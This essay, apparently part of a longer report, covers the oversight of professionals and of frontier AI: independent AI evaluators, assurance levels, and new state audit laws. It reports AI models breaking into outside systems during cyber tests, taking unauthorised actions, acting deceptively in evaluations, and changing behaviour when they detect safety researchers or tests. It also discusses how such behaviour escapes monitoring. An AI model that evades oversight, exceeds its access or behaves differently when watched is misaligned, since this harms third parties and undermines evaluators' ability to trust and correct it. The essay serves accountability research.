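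Revalidation finally began in December 2012. Each doctor has an annual appraisal and collects evidence such as training records, complaints and feedback from patients and colleagues. Every five years a senior doctor, usually at the same employer, recommends that the GMC renew the doctor's license or defer the decision, or reports that the doctor has not taken part. The senior doctor knows more about local problems than a distant regulator could, but may be reluctant to lose a colleague who would be hard to replace.

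Keith Pearson reviewed revalidation for the GMC in 2017. He found that appraisals had become regular and that employers supervised doctors more closely, but that many doctors found the paperwork a burden and few patients knew about revalidation. A larger evaluation by a group of universities, published in 2018, found that many doctors had changed nothing after their latest appraisal. Neither could establish whether patients were safer. The GMC had brought nearly all doctors into the system within about three years, so there was no good comparison group like the one Lamoreaux had.

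Appraisal would probably not have stopped Shipman, who was popular with his patients and could have produced a good file. David Spiegelhalter and colleagues showed in 2003 that routine statistical monitoring of death rates could have flagged both Shipman and the Bristol surgeons years before anyone stopped them. Such monitoring produces false alarms, and a doctor with many elderly patients will have more deaths, so somebody still has to investigate. But a doctor who is hiding something has much less control over the number of deaths than over an appraisal folder.

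### Trust in doctors since 2020

Trust can also fall sharply while the quality of the work stays much the same. Roy Perlis and colleagues repeatedly surveyed adults in all 50 American states. The share who had a lot of trust in physicians and hospitals fell from 71.5% in April 2020 to 40.1% in January 2024. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who rated doctors' honesty and ethics highly fell from 77% in 2020 to 53% in 2024.

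Doctors cannot have become that much worse in under four years. Training one takes at least seven years after college, so most doctors practicing in 2024 were already practicing in 2020, with the same licenses and largely the same skills. Hospitals were under strain, so some patients surely got worse care, but hardly enough to explain the fall in trust. Part of the fall was a return to normal after a surge of goodwill early in the pandemic, since Gallup's figure had been 65% in 2019. The rest may reflect arguments over vaccines and restrictions, or anger about costs and waiting times.

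The loss of trust still had consequences. Perlis and colleagues found that people with less trust were less likely to have had a COVID-19 or flu vaccine. Most of them were free to refuse, so by O'Neill's test their vaccination choices are better evidence of distrust than their survey answers.

British doctors kept more of the public's trust. In Ipsos polls, more than 80% of people still trusted them to tell the truth in 2024. Revalidation is unlikely to be the reason, because the figure was already 90% in 2007, after the Bristol and Shipman scandals and five years before the checks began.

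## AI evaluators working by agreement with the companies, 2018 to 2026

The best-known early audit of commercial AI did not need the companies' permission. In 2018 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that classified faces as male or female, using photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. All three companies released new versions within seven months. When Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test, the error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points.

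This audit resembled a good product test because anyone with access to the software could repeat it, and a wrong answer was obvious. Hiring software was harder to check from outside, because only the vendor and its customers knew how it had scored each applicant. In January 2021 one vendor, HireVue, publicized an audit it had commissioned from a consultancy run by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. The audit covered only one use of the software, testing people early in their careers. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution complained that HireVue's announcement made the audit sound broader than it was, which is another example of the expectation gap.

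### Who funds the evaluators and who lets them in

Evaluators of the most capable AI models need even more cooperation. Anyone can question a public chatbot, but only the company can let outsiders test a model before release, read its full written reasoning or find out how the company's staff use it.

METR began in 2022 as a team inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. It is funded by donations, including about $17 million committed in 2024 by the Audacious Project, which pools money from large donors. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens, the units of text that the companies charge customers for.

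In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Its recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND Corporation program. That program received money from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving always intended the money for METR, but admits having no proof.

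These ties would be a serious problem for an accountant, and they damage METR's independence in appearance. They do not prove that METR has softened a finding, and its reviews of Anthropic contain considerable criticism. The free tokens probably matter less than Gyges thinks. METR could buy tokens for public models, but nobody sells access to unreleased ones, so a company's strongest hold over METR is its power to end that access.

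Apollo Research, founded in London in 2023, specializes in testing whether AI models deceive people. In 2025 it advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4, which had been deceptive unusually often in Apollo's tests. Anthropic published the advice when it launched a later version that it considered safer. Anthropic deserves credit for this, but the public learned of the warning because the company chose to publish it.

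Transluce, a nonprofit research lab founded in 2024, does much of its work on publicly available models. It sees less than an evaluator with special access, but it doesn't need anyone's approval to publish its findings.

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. Its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Taxpayers fund both institutes, so neither depends on AI companies or their investors for money. But both began by relying on companies to grant access voluntarily, and their governments may want their own countries' AI industries to succeed, which could bias the institutes' work.

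According to Brundage and colleagues, companies usually grant auditors access through individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees, and companies can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Access to documents may not be enough for an audit. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, says in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents is as helpless as one with none. He thinks auditors mostly need to talk to people.

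### Four levels of assurance

Because evaluators' access varies so much, two reports described as independent can deserve very different amounts of confidence. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference.

An AAL-1 auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. An AAL-2 auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's word and assesses risks across the whole company. An AAL-3 auditor takes still less for granted. Only an AAL-4 auditor can rule out that the company has deceived them about something important.

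A lapse at Anthropic shows why the higher levels matter. In August 2026 the company disclosed that it had left its bioweapon filters off for eleven months in about 133 million conversations with its contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An AAL-1 auditor who tested only the public version of a model could have found its filters working. An AAL-2 auditor might have discovered the gap by asking where else the company used the model. But an auditor who relied on the company's list of uses would still miss anything left off it. Price Waterhouse had the same problem when it relied on forged documents at McKesson & Robbins.

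Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 "the peak of current practices". Most outside assessments fall short of it because they use only public information and public products. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for the most capable AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It considers AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible.

Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo, Transluce or UL Solutions, which might gain work if companies commissioned more audits. That interest may have influenced the paper's recommendations. But its low rating of current practice is more believable because some of the contributors were rating their own employers' work.

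An evaluator may be able to conclude little from a typical test before release. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, using the same kind of remote connection that customers use and a small amount of extra information from the company. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve. METR had run out of sufficiently hard tasks, so it could not set an upper limit on the model's capability. It still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgment partly on earlier trends and on what Anthropic had told it.

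### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's arguments that its models are safe. For the first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read unredacted drafts and agreed that the risk was very low.

The next year's reviews were more critical. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey of how people used the model, which METR said was too small and asked questions that were too coarse. METR also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion, because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field in the months since its release. It would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence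 alone.

METR published two versions of this review. One assessed the report as METR first received it, and the other took into account the corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. Readers can therefore see what was wrong with the report before Anthropic fixed it. Financial auditors usually settle such disagreements with companies in private, and investors see only the final accounts.

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic published a new risk report that raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting on goals their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". METR's staff read the internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that "low" was right.

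They agreed mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic damage. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train models to behave well, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Limited capability becomes a weaker argument as models improve, so their agreement is much less reassuring about 2027 than about July 2026.

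Jurkovic and colleagues became more worried after reading examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report. They concluded that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues say it redacted nothing, and its comments led to small improvements but did not change any conclusion. That counts in Anthropic's favor, but a veto can mislead the public even if every published review is honest. If companies commission ten reviews, four are harsh, and the companies block three of those, the public sees one harsh review out of seven instead of four out of ten.

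METR got much better access for its next project, a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on it, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The study had several features of an AAL-2 audit. At 40 hours a week, the staff spent about 1,100 hours on it, a twentieth of what Price Waterhouse spent on McKesson's accounts for 1937. More hours don't guarantee a good audit, and Price Waterhouse's work failed to protect McKesson's investors, but Anthropic is also far more complicated than a drug wholesaler.

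METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The public could check little of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help competitors. This time METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and to say whether its findings depended on them, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

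Since 1941 the SEC has made auditors explain when they leave out a normal procedure. METR's table similarly shows readers how much they are taking on trust, though it can't replace the missing evidence. Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review, when it had a veto, but redacted a great deal in November, when it had a narrower right. A likely reason is that METR had seen much more that was worth keeping secret. Better access for evaluators may therefore make their public reports better founded but harder to check.

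One comparison between the public and private versions of a report has become public. In its public report in August, Anthropic described AI's boost to its research as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was defensible, but "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

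METR accepted Anthropic's low estimates of risk in October 2025 and in May, October and November 2026. That record resembles the old peer reviews of audit firms, which no large firm ever failed. METR may have been right each time, and unlike most of those reviewers, it has published detailed objections to the evidence, which outsiders can debate. But nobody has yet seen what happens when METR concludes that a leading company's model is too dangerous.

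METR has also tried examining several companies at once. Its pilot study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape their developers' control. The companies had a say over which non-public evidence METR could use, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. Studying several companies together makes METR a little less dependent on any one of them, since the work could continue if one withdrew.

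### Epoch AI and OpenAI's money

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, released a benchmark called FrontierMath in November 2024. Mathematicians had written hundreds of very difficult new problems for it, and existing models solved about 2% of them. On December 20 OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. Epoch then disclosed for the first time, in an acknowledgment added to its paper, that OpenAI had supported the project.

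In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch complained online that many of the mathematicians had not known about the funding. It then emerged that OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and their solutions. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, said OpenAI's contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. He said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems.

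No one showed that OpenAI had broken this promise. The secrecy damaged Epoch's independence in appearance more than the money did. Disclosing the funding would have let mathematicians decline to take part and let readers treat the 25% score with more caution.

Epoch apologized and disclosed who owned the problems and who could see them. It also prepared a set of 50 problems whose solutions it would keep from OpenAI. Outsiders can use these to test the promise. Suppose a model can really solve 10% of such problems, but training on the known solutions has raised its score to 25%. It should then solve about five of the 50 held-back problems instead of 12 or 13.

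In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released, and it scored about 10%. The December figure may still have been accurate, because OpenAI had used a different version of the model with more computing power, and Epoch had since changed the set of problems. But customers now had a figure for the product they could buy, and Epoch had published a result that embarrassed its funder. Disclosure, a held-back sample of problems and a repeat test do more to repair trust than a promise to be more careful.

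### Intrusions that the companies disclosed

In July 2026 OpenAI and then Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) points out that the public learned of these intrusions only because the companies chose to reveal them. No outside auditor had found them, and the intrusions by Anthropic's models had gone unnoticed for months. Freedman and Hadfield want the government to license private verifiers, which gives them a reason to stress this point, but they are largely right about it.

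However, Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's models had broken into, noticed suspicious activity itself, so OpenAI could not have counted on keeping the matter quiet. Victims who notice an intrusion can expose it, much as a burst boiler exposes a bad inspection. OpenAI seems to have been slower to reveal another incident, in which its agents took over an old German-language website. Moody (2026) reports in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that the company had apparently known about it for many months.

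Outsiders did help once they became involved. METR investigated the OpenAI intrusion in August. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), who campaign against building superhuman AI, say in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the public then learned the intrusion was much worse than the first announcements had implied.

Anthropic had found its first three incidents by searching about 141,000 records of tests. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, it found a fourth in a set the first search had missed, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Preparing to share the records had exposed a problem before METR read any of them. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. That is reassuring if the search worked, but outsiders have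 only the company's word that it did, and the company's first search had missed an incident.

The evaluators' own work was part of the problem. All four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in tests built by the same outside partner. These tests were supposed to have no internet connection but had one by mistake. Britain's AISI had a similar incident, although it had allowed internet access deliberately, as was then its normal practice. Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 test runs (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026)). AISI published its own report on August 4 and has since changed its practice on internet access. METR (2026) said a first scan of its own tests found no evidence of such intrusions.

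Evaluators may have to switch off an AI model's safeguards to learn what it can do. This could endanger people outside the laboratory, which testing a fuse rarely does, so somebody needs to check whether the evaluators' tests are safe. AISI deserves credit for publishing its own failure, much as *Consumer Reports* does for its 2007 retraction.

### Models that respond to who is asking

Testers in other fields have also faced products built to pass the test. Volkswagen even programmed its diesel cars to recognize an emissions test. On the road, some of them emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers exposed this by measuring the exhaust while the cars were being driven, when the software did not detect a test. Testing an AI model without it noticing is much harder, because it can pick up clues from almost anything in a conversation, even if nobody programmed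 it to.

In August 2026 Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues at Transluce published an experiment on whether models behave differently depending on who seems to be using them. They made up 280 user profiles in four equal groups:

- well-known people in AI, especially safety researchers;
- invented people with the same employers;
- celebrities from other fields;
- ordinary Americans.

They gave Claude each identity through an email address and a short note about the user's background, which is the kind of information a programming assistant often has anyway. The tasks themselves did not change. Claude had to predict its own behavior in ethical dilemmas, estimate its chance of solving hard problems, grade answers and respond to requests that might or might not be harmful. Each profile went through 100 examples of each task. The researchers then calculated

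shift = average result for this user − average result for ordinary Americans.

For the well-known AI people, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would do what it had said it would, and 1.5 points less confident that it would solve hard problems. It graded answers 0.11 points lower out of ten. These shifts were small but too consistent to be chance.

Some individuals had a larger effect. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its own predictions fell by 5.0 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious. Claude clearly treated Askell differently, but the difference was not very large. The fall in confidence was nearly eight standard deviations from the average for ordinary users, mainly because ordinary users differed from each other by only about 0.6 points.

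Other models showed the effect too. Zhong and colleagues tested Askell's identity on 24 models from six families. Of these, 22 reported lower confidence, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. When they ran all 280 profiles on a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, the profiles of safety researchers again produced most of the largest shifts, but Askell's ranked only 45th.

Evaluators cannot reliably catch this by reading the model's written reasoning. Some older models mentioned the user's identity, Claude Opus 4.5 in 30% of cases and GLM-4.6 in 64%, but the newest Claude and GPT models did so in less than 3%, although their behavior still shifted. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field."

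The experiment did not find a model hiding dangerous behavior from safety researchers. Much of it measured models' predictions about their own behavior, which may differ from what they would do. But evaluators' names had the most effect, and an auditor needs to know how a model behaves with everyone else.

Using a false name would help, although models can sometimes recognize a writer's style. An auditor could also run the same tests under several identities and compare the results, but small differences take many more trials to detect than large ones. Suppose a model breaks a rule in half of all trials, and recognizing the auditor lowers that rate by 1.4 percentage points. The auditor would need about 20,000 trials under each of two identities to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. A difference of 7.3 points would take about 740. Running 20,000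 trials is practical with short questions, but not with software projects that each take hours.

Chiodo would rather sample a model's behavior when there are no signs of a test, which is roughly how researchers caught Volkswagen. Steinhardt objects that random samples of ordinary use do not reveal new problems before they happen. Both are probably right, since ordinary use shows what a model does now, but deliberate tests are needed to show what it might do in new situations.

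A model may also recognize that it is being tested. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Apollo had decided not to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, a decision that told readers more than a clean report would have. The model's reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, so Apollo thought the test results would reveal little without much more work.

### What the public thinks of evaluators

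In a Gallup survey published in 2025, about seven in ten Americans said that independent experts should test AI systems for safety, far more than wanted the government or the companies to do it. This shows support for independent testing in general, but it doesn't show that people trust METR, Apollo or AISI. Most people have probably never heard of these organizations, so even a poll that named them would largely measure reactions to words like "independent" and "institute".

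People's use of chatbots is not much more informative. By O'Neill's test, it would be evidence of trust in the evaluators only if people knew which models had passed an outside test and could choose between those and models that had not. The companies' behavior is a little more informative. They quote outside evaluators when they launch new models, presumably because they expect this to reassure somebody, whether a business customer, an official or a journalist.

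## Laws and proposals that create AI auditors, 2021 to 2026

In 2021, New York City passed Local Law 144, one of the first laws anywhere to require an independent audit of an AI system. The law covers a simpler kind of AI than the most capable models, whose evaluators still work mostly by invitation.

The law covers software that scores job applicants and largely replaces the employer's own judgment. An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software. For each sex and ethnic group, the auditor calculates

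impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group.

If the software passes 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a poor ratio and keep using the software, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. An employer without a posted audit may be breaking the law, using software the law doesn't cover, or using no such software. Employers decide for themselves whether their software replaces enough human judgment to be covered, and an employer with a poor ratio has a reason to decide that it doesn't, because publishing the figure could help a rejected applicant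 sue.

New York State's comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. City officials had looked at 32 companies and found one violation. The comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. The city had relied mainly on complaints, but applicants are unlikely to complain about software they don't know about, and the city received only two complaints in two years.

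### Illinois makes audits compulsory

On July 6, 2026, Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of the companies that build the most capable AI models, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law, SB 315, applies in full to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. From January 2028, each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

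The independence rule in the bill's engrossed text, a version from before final passage, bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other (Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size can depend on the audit's result. The developer still chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the next year, so a lenient auditor may still win more work.

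Auditors can see everything they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, but the developer can require them to work on its premises and can restrict their notes and copies. These limits protect secrets, but they would make it harder for anyone to inspect the audit later. The PCAOB's inspectors depend on auditors' working papers, and an AI auditor might not be allowed to keep any.

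Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer may remove trade secrets and information that could endanger security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can. Under the engrossed text, the developer may make the same redactions in the copy that state officials can request.

A developer that skips the audit, or breaks certain other parts of the law, faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the law fully covers, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. The engrossed text sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a false report and doesn't require anyone to repeat any of the auditor's work.

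The audit also checks only whether the developer has complied with the law, which includes following a framework that the developer writes itself. The law lists topics the framework must cover, such as how the company secures unreleased models, but sets no maximum level of risk. A company could therefore make weak commitments, keep them, and receive a clean report. Taking that report to mean that the company's models were safe would be an example of the expectation gap.

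One requirement that goes beyond paperwork is that the auditor must assess whether the developer has given senior staff enough power to carry out the framework. Arthur Andersen's accounting experts lacked that kind of power over its Houston office.

Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have spent more than a century developing such standards, but AI auditors have few to follow. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what assessors intend. Illinois has given the profession until 2028 to work out what a competent audit involves.

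### How California's SB 813 changed

California took the opposite approach, setting rules for auditors without requiring AI companies to hire them. Its legislators had repeatedly proposed compulsory audits and then dropped them. An early version of the state's 2025 law on frontier developers, for example, would have required annual audits. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes a letter from business groups that suggests why legislators dropped the audits. The groups objected that AI auditors had no common standards and no professional body to hold them to account.

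SB 813 originally rewarded AI developers for choosing an audit. If a state-approved private body certified a model, its developer would be immune from civil lawsuits over harm the model caused, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarizes the later drafts, which narrowed the bill. One replaced immunity with a presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to disprove. The next dropped that protection and proposed a state commission to designate independent verification organizations (IVOs). By June 2026, the proposed commission's main job was to write standards for AI audits.

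On August 24 legislators also removed the commission and its standards, and made clear that no company had to undergo an audit. A letter from the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association that still opposed the bill, describes these changes. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 9.

In an article on July 29, Weil had wrongly written that SB 813 "failed this session". The bill had passed the Senate by 31 votes to 7, and an Assembly committee had considered it on July 1. But the protection from lawsuits, which Weil objected to, had failed.

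The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to write criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. An IVO may charge the company it assesses market rates, but its payment must not depend on the outcome and the company must not control it. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a suitable audit of that system is relevant but does not decide the case.

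The Business Software Alliance, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, complained that an IVO needs no minimum experience and can propose its own methods. It also worried that companies would feel pressure to buy audits in case they were sued. Its first complaint is reasonable, because a state designation will impress people who know nothing about the auditor's methods. But Illinois's 1877 medical law left "good standing" undefined, and an energetic board turned those words into detailed requirements for colleges. California's criteria could become equally demanding or stay vague.

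A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. After that, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state AI laws. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate auditors and remove them from the register. Registered auditors may not seek a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier draft would have barred them from taking one for 12 months afterwards, according to the digests in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The weaker rule lets auditors apply to the company as soon as the audit ends, and those who hope to do so may soften their reports.

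Registration will make it easier to find out who an auditor is, but the digest does not describe an exam like the ones chartered accountants had to pass. People may also overestimate what the laws require of AI companies. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to California's "new audit requirements", although SB 813 does not require any company to be audited.

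Illinois has chosen to require AI audits before there is an organized profession to carry them out, as Parliament did with company audits in 1844. California is trying to organize the profession first. The two laws may complement each other, since Illinois will create paying customers and an auditor there could cite a Californian designation.

### Other states, Europe and Congress

Connecticut passed a law in spring 2026 that sets up a pilot with up to five approved independent verification organizations (IVOs). According to Weil, certification by one of them will help a company in court but won't fully protect it. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend how to license IVOs, and legislators may consider a bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

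The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, but does not require outside testers. Companies that sign the safety chapter of a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, agree to use qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched and found nobody suitable. Meta refused to sign the code. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers who break the rules. For AI in products such as medical devices, the Act relies largely on the existing system that PIP's breast implants passed through, in which manufacturers choose and pay private certifiers.

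Members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. It would require the largest developers to hire federally licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs). A June draft, under another name, called for audits twice a year. It would have let a federal center license IVOs, revoke their licenses, receive their results and refer violations to the attorney general. The bill had not become law by early December, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its term ends in January 2027.

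A federal law might replace state rules as well as add to them. Anthropic's own draft variation on the FRONTIER Act leaked in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it stronger in some respects and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Illinois's engrossed text is gentler and would let a developer follow a federal law instead of the state's if the federal rules are at least as strict and also require independent audits.

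### Licensed verifiers, insurers or public auditors

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the main argument for IVOs under the name "regulatory markets". In her proposal, a government sets the safety outcomes it wants and licenses several private organizations to achieve them. Each AI developer must buy oversight from one of these organizations, which compete to find better and cheaper methods. The government withdraws the license of any organization that fails to deliver the outcomes. Supporters think private specialists can keep up with AI better than legislators or civil servants can. Fathom, a nonprofit, turned a related proposal into model legislation and sponsored SB 813.

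Weil objects that developers would choose their own IVOs and prefer lenient ones, much as issuers of mortgage-backed securities could shop around for a generous rating agency. The threat of losing a license helps only if the government can recognize leniency. But Weil argues that a government with the expertise to do that would have less need for IVOs.

The second half of this argument is overstated, because checking a sample of work takes the same kind of experts as doing the work, but far fewer of them. In Gujarat, back-checks on a fifth of the readings were part of a system that greatly reduced false reports, and the PCAOB seems to have improved audits by inspecting a small share of them. A government might be able to hire 30 experts to check IVOs even if it could not hire 500 to replace them.

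Rare disasters are a harder problem for regulatory markets, because a government cannot judge an IVO by outcomes that have not happened yet. Suppose the companies overseen by a lenient IVO have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and those overseen by a strict one have a 0.1% chance. The chance of a spotless record after five years is about 95% (0.99⁵) for the lenient IVO and about 99.5% for the strict one. The government would have to judge their methods instead, and Weil is right that it would need experts to do so.

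In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to developers, to prevent "evaluator shopping", according to The Decoder. It also suggested government or pooled funding, so that no evaluator would depend on a single developer. The proposal, which neither Illinois nor California adopted, would bring AI audits closer to the reformed system in Gujarat, where plants could not choose their auditors.

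Weil would instead require AI developers to buy liability insurance. The insurer would pay for harm a developer caused, so it would want an accurate estimate of the risk. It could hire evaluators, charge more when a developer hid information, and refuse coverage until the developer fixed a problem. Rival banks had this kind of power over the City of Glasgow Bank in 1878. The government would only have to set the minimum coverage and make sure insurers could pay claims.

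Weil's main precedent is UL, which he thinks earned its authority while it answered to fire insurers. UL's history only partly supports this, because manufacturers were already paying for tests then.

Insurers have little data on AI disasters, but Weil points out that they covered satellites and nuclear reactors before either had much of an accident record. He admits that insurance does not work for the most extreme risks, because no insurer could pay for them. He cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If an AI developer had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a loss that large, and its policy paid at most $10 billion, the expected loss would be $1.6 billion a year for society but only $1 million for the insurer. The insurer would therefore not find it worthwhile to spend more than $1 million a year on removing the risk.

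For such risks, Weil wants insurers to publish their assessments and to be liable for false ones, with continued public oversight. He also suggests making every developer pay a share of the cost when one of them causes a catastrophe, as American nuclear operators must after an accident, and letting courts award large damages after a near miss. He argues that many precautions against ordinary losses, such as better security and monitoring, would also make a catastrophe less likely. This is plausible for a model that escapes during a test, but less convincing for one that behaves well until it can do enormous damage, because the insurer would have no small losses to learn from.

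Other critics distrust private auditors altogether and want public bodies to do more of the checking. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, warned in 2023 that relying on audits could strengthen those companies' power. In 2024 it examined what AI regulators could learn from the Food and Drug Administration, whose own staff decide whether a drug can go on sale. Fees from drug companies pay for most of these reviews, but a company cannot take its application to a more lenient agency.

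Public auditors could demand evidence by law and would not have to win repeat business. But governments have trouble matching AI companies' salaries, and elected politicians can turn against an agency, as the House of Representatives did against the PCAOB in 2025. A public agency could also work alongside insurers, concentrating on the catastrophes they have little reason to price and leaving more ordinary risks to them.

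### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed on September 12, 2026 that AI companies bring in outside evaluators and give them access similar to an employee's. Anthropic already published hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Evaluators with this access may find things that the company's own reports leave out.

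Apollo Research, which hopes to do this work, gives more technical reasons in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outside testers have often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then the company's own staff may have been using it for months, and a model trying to escape control could have done so already. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every copy of the model, and testers cannot learn this from the model alone. According to Apollo, the problem behind OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so tests of the final version could not have caught it.

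In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving this access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture and talking to several other organizations, including Hugging Face. It had signed an accord at the White House in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

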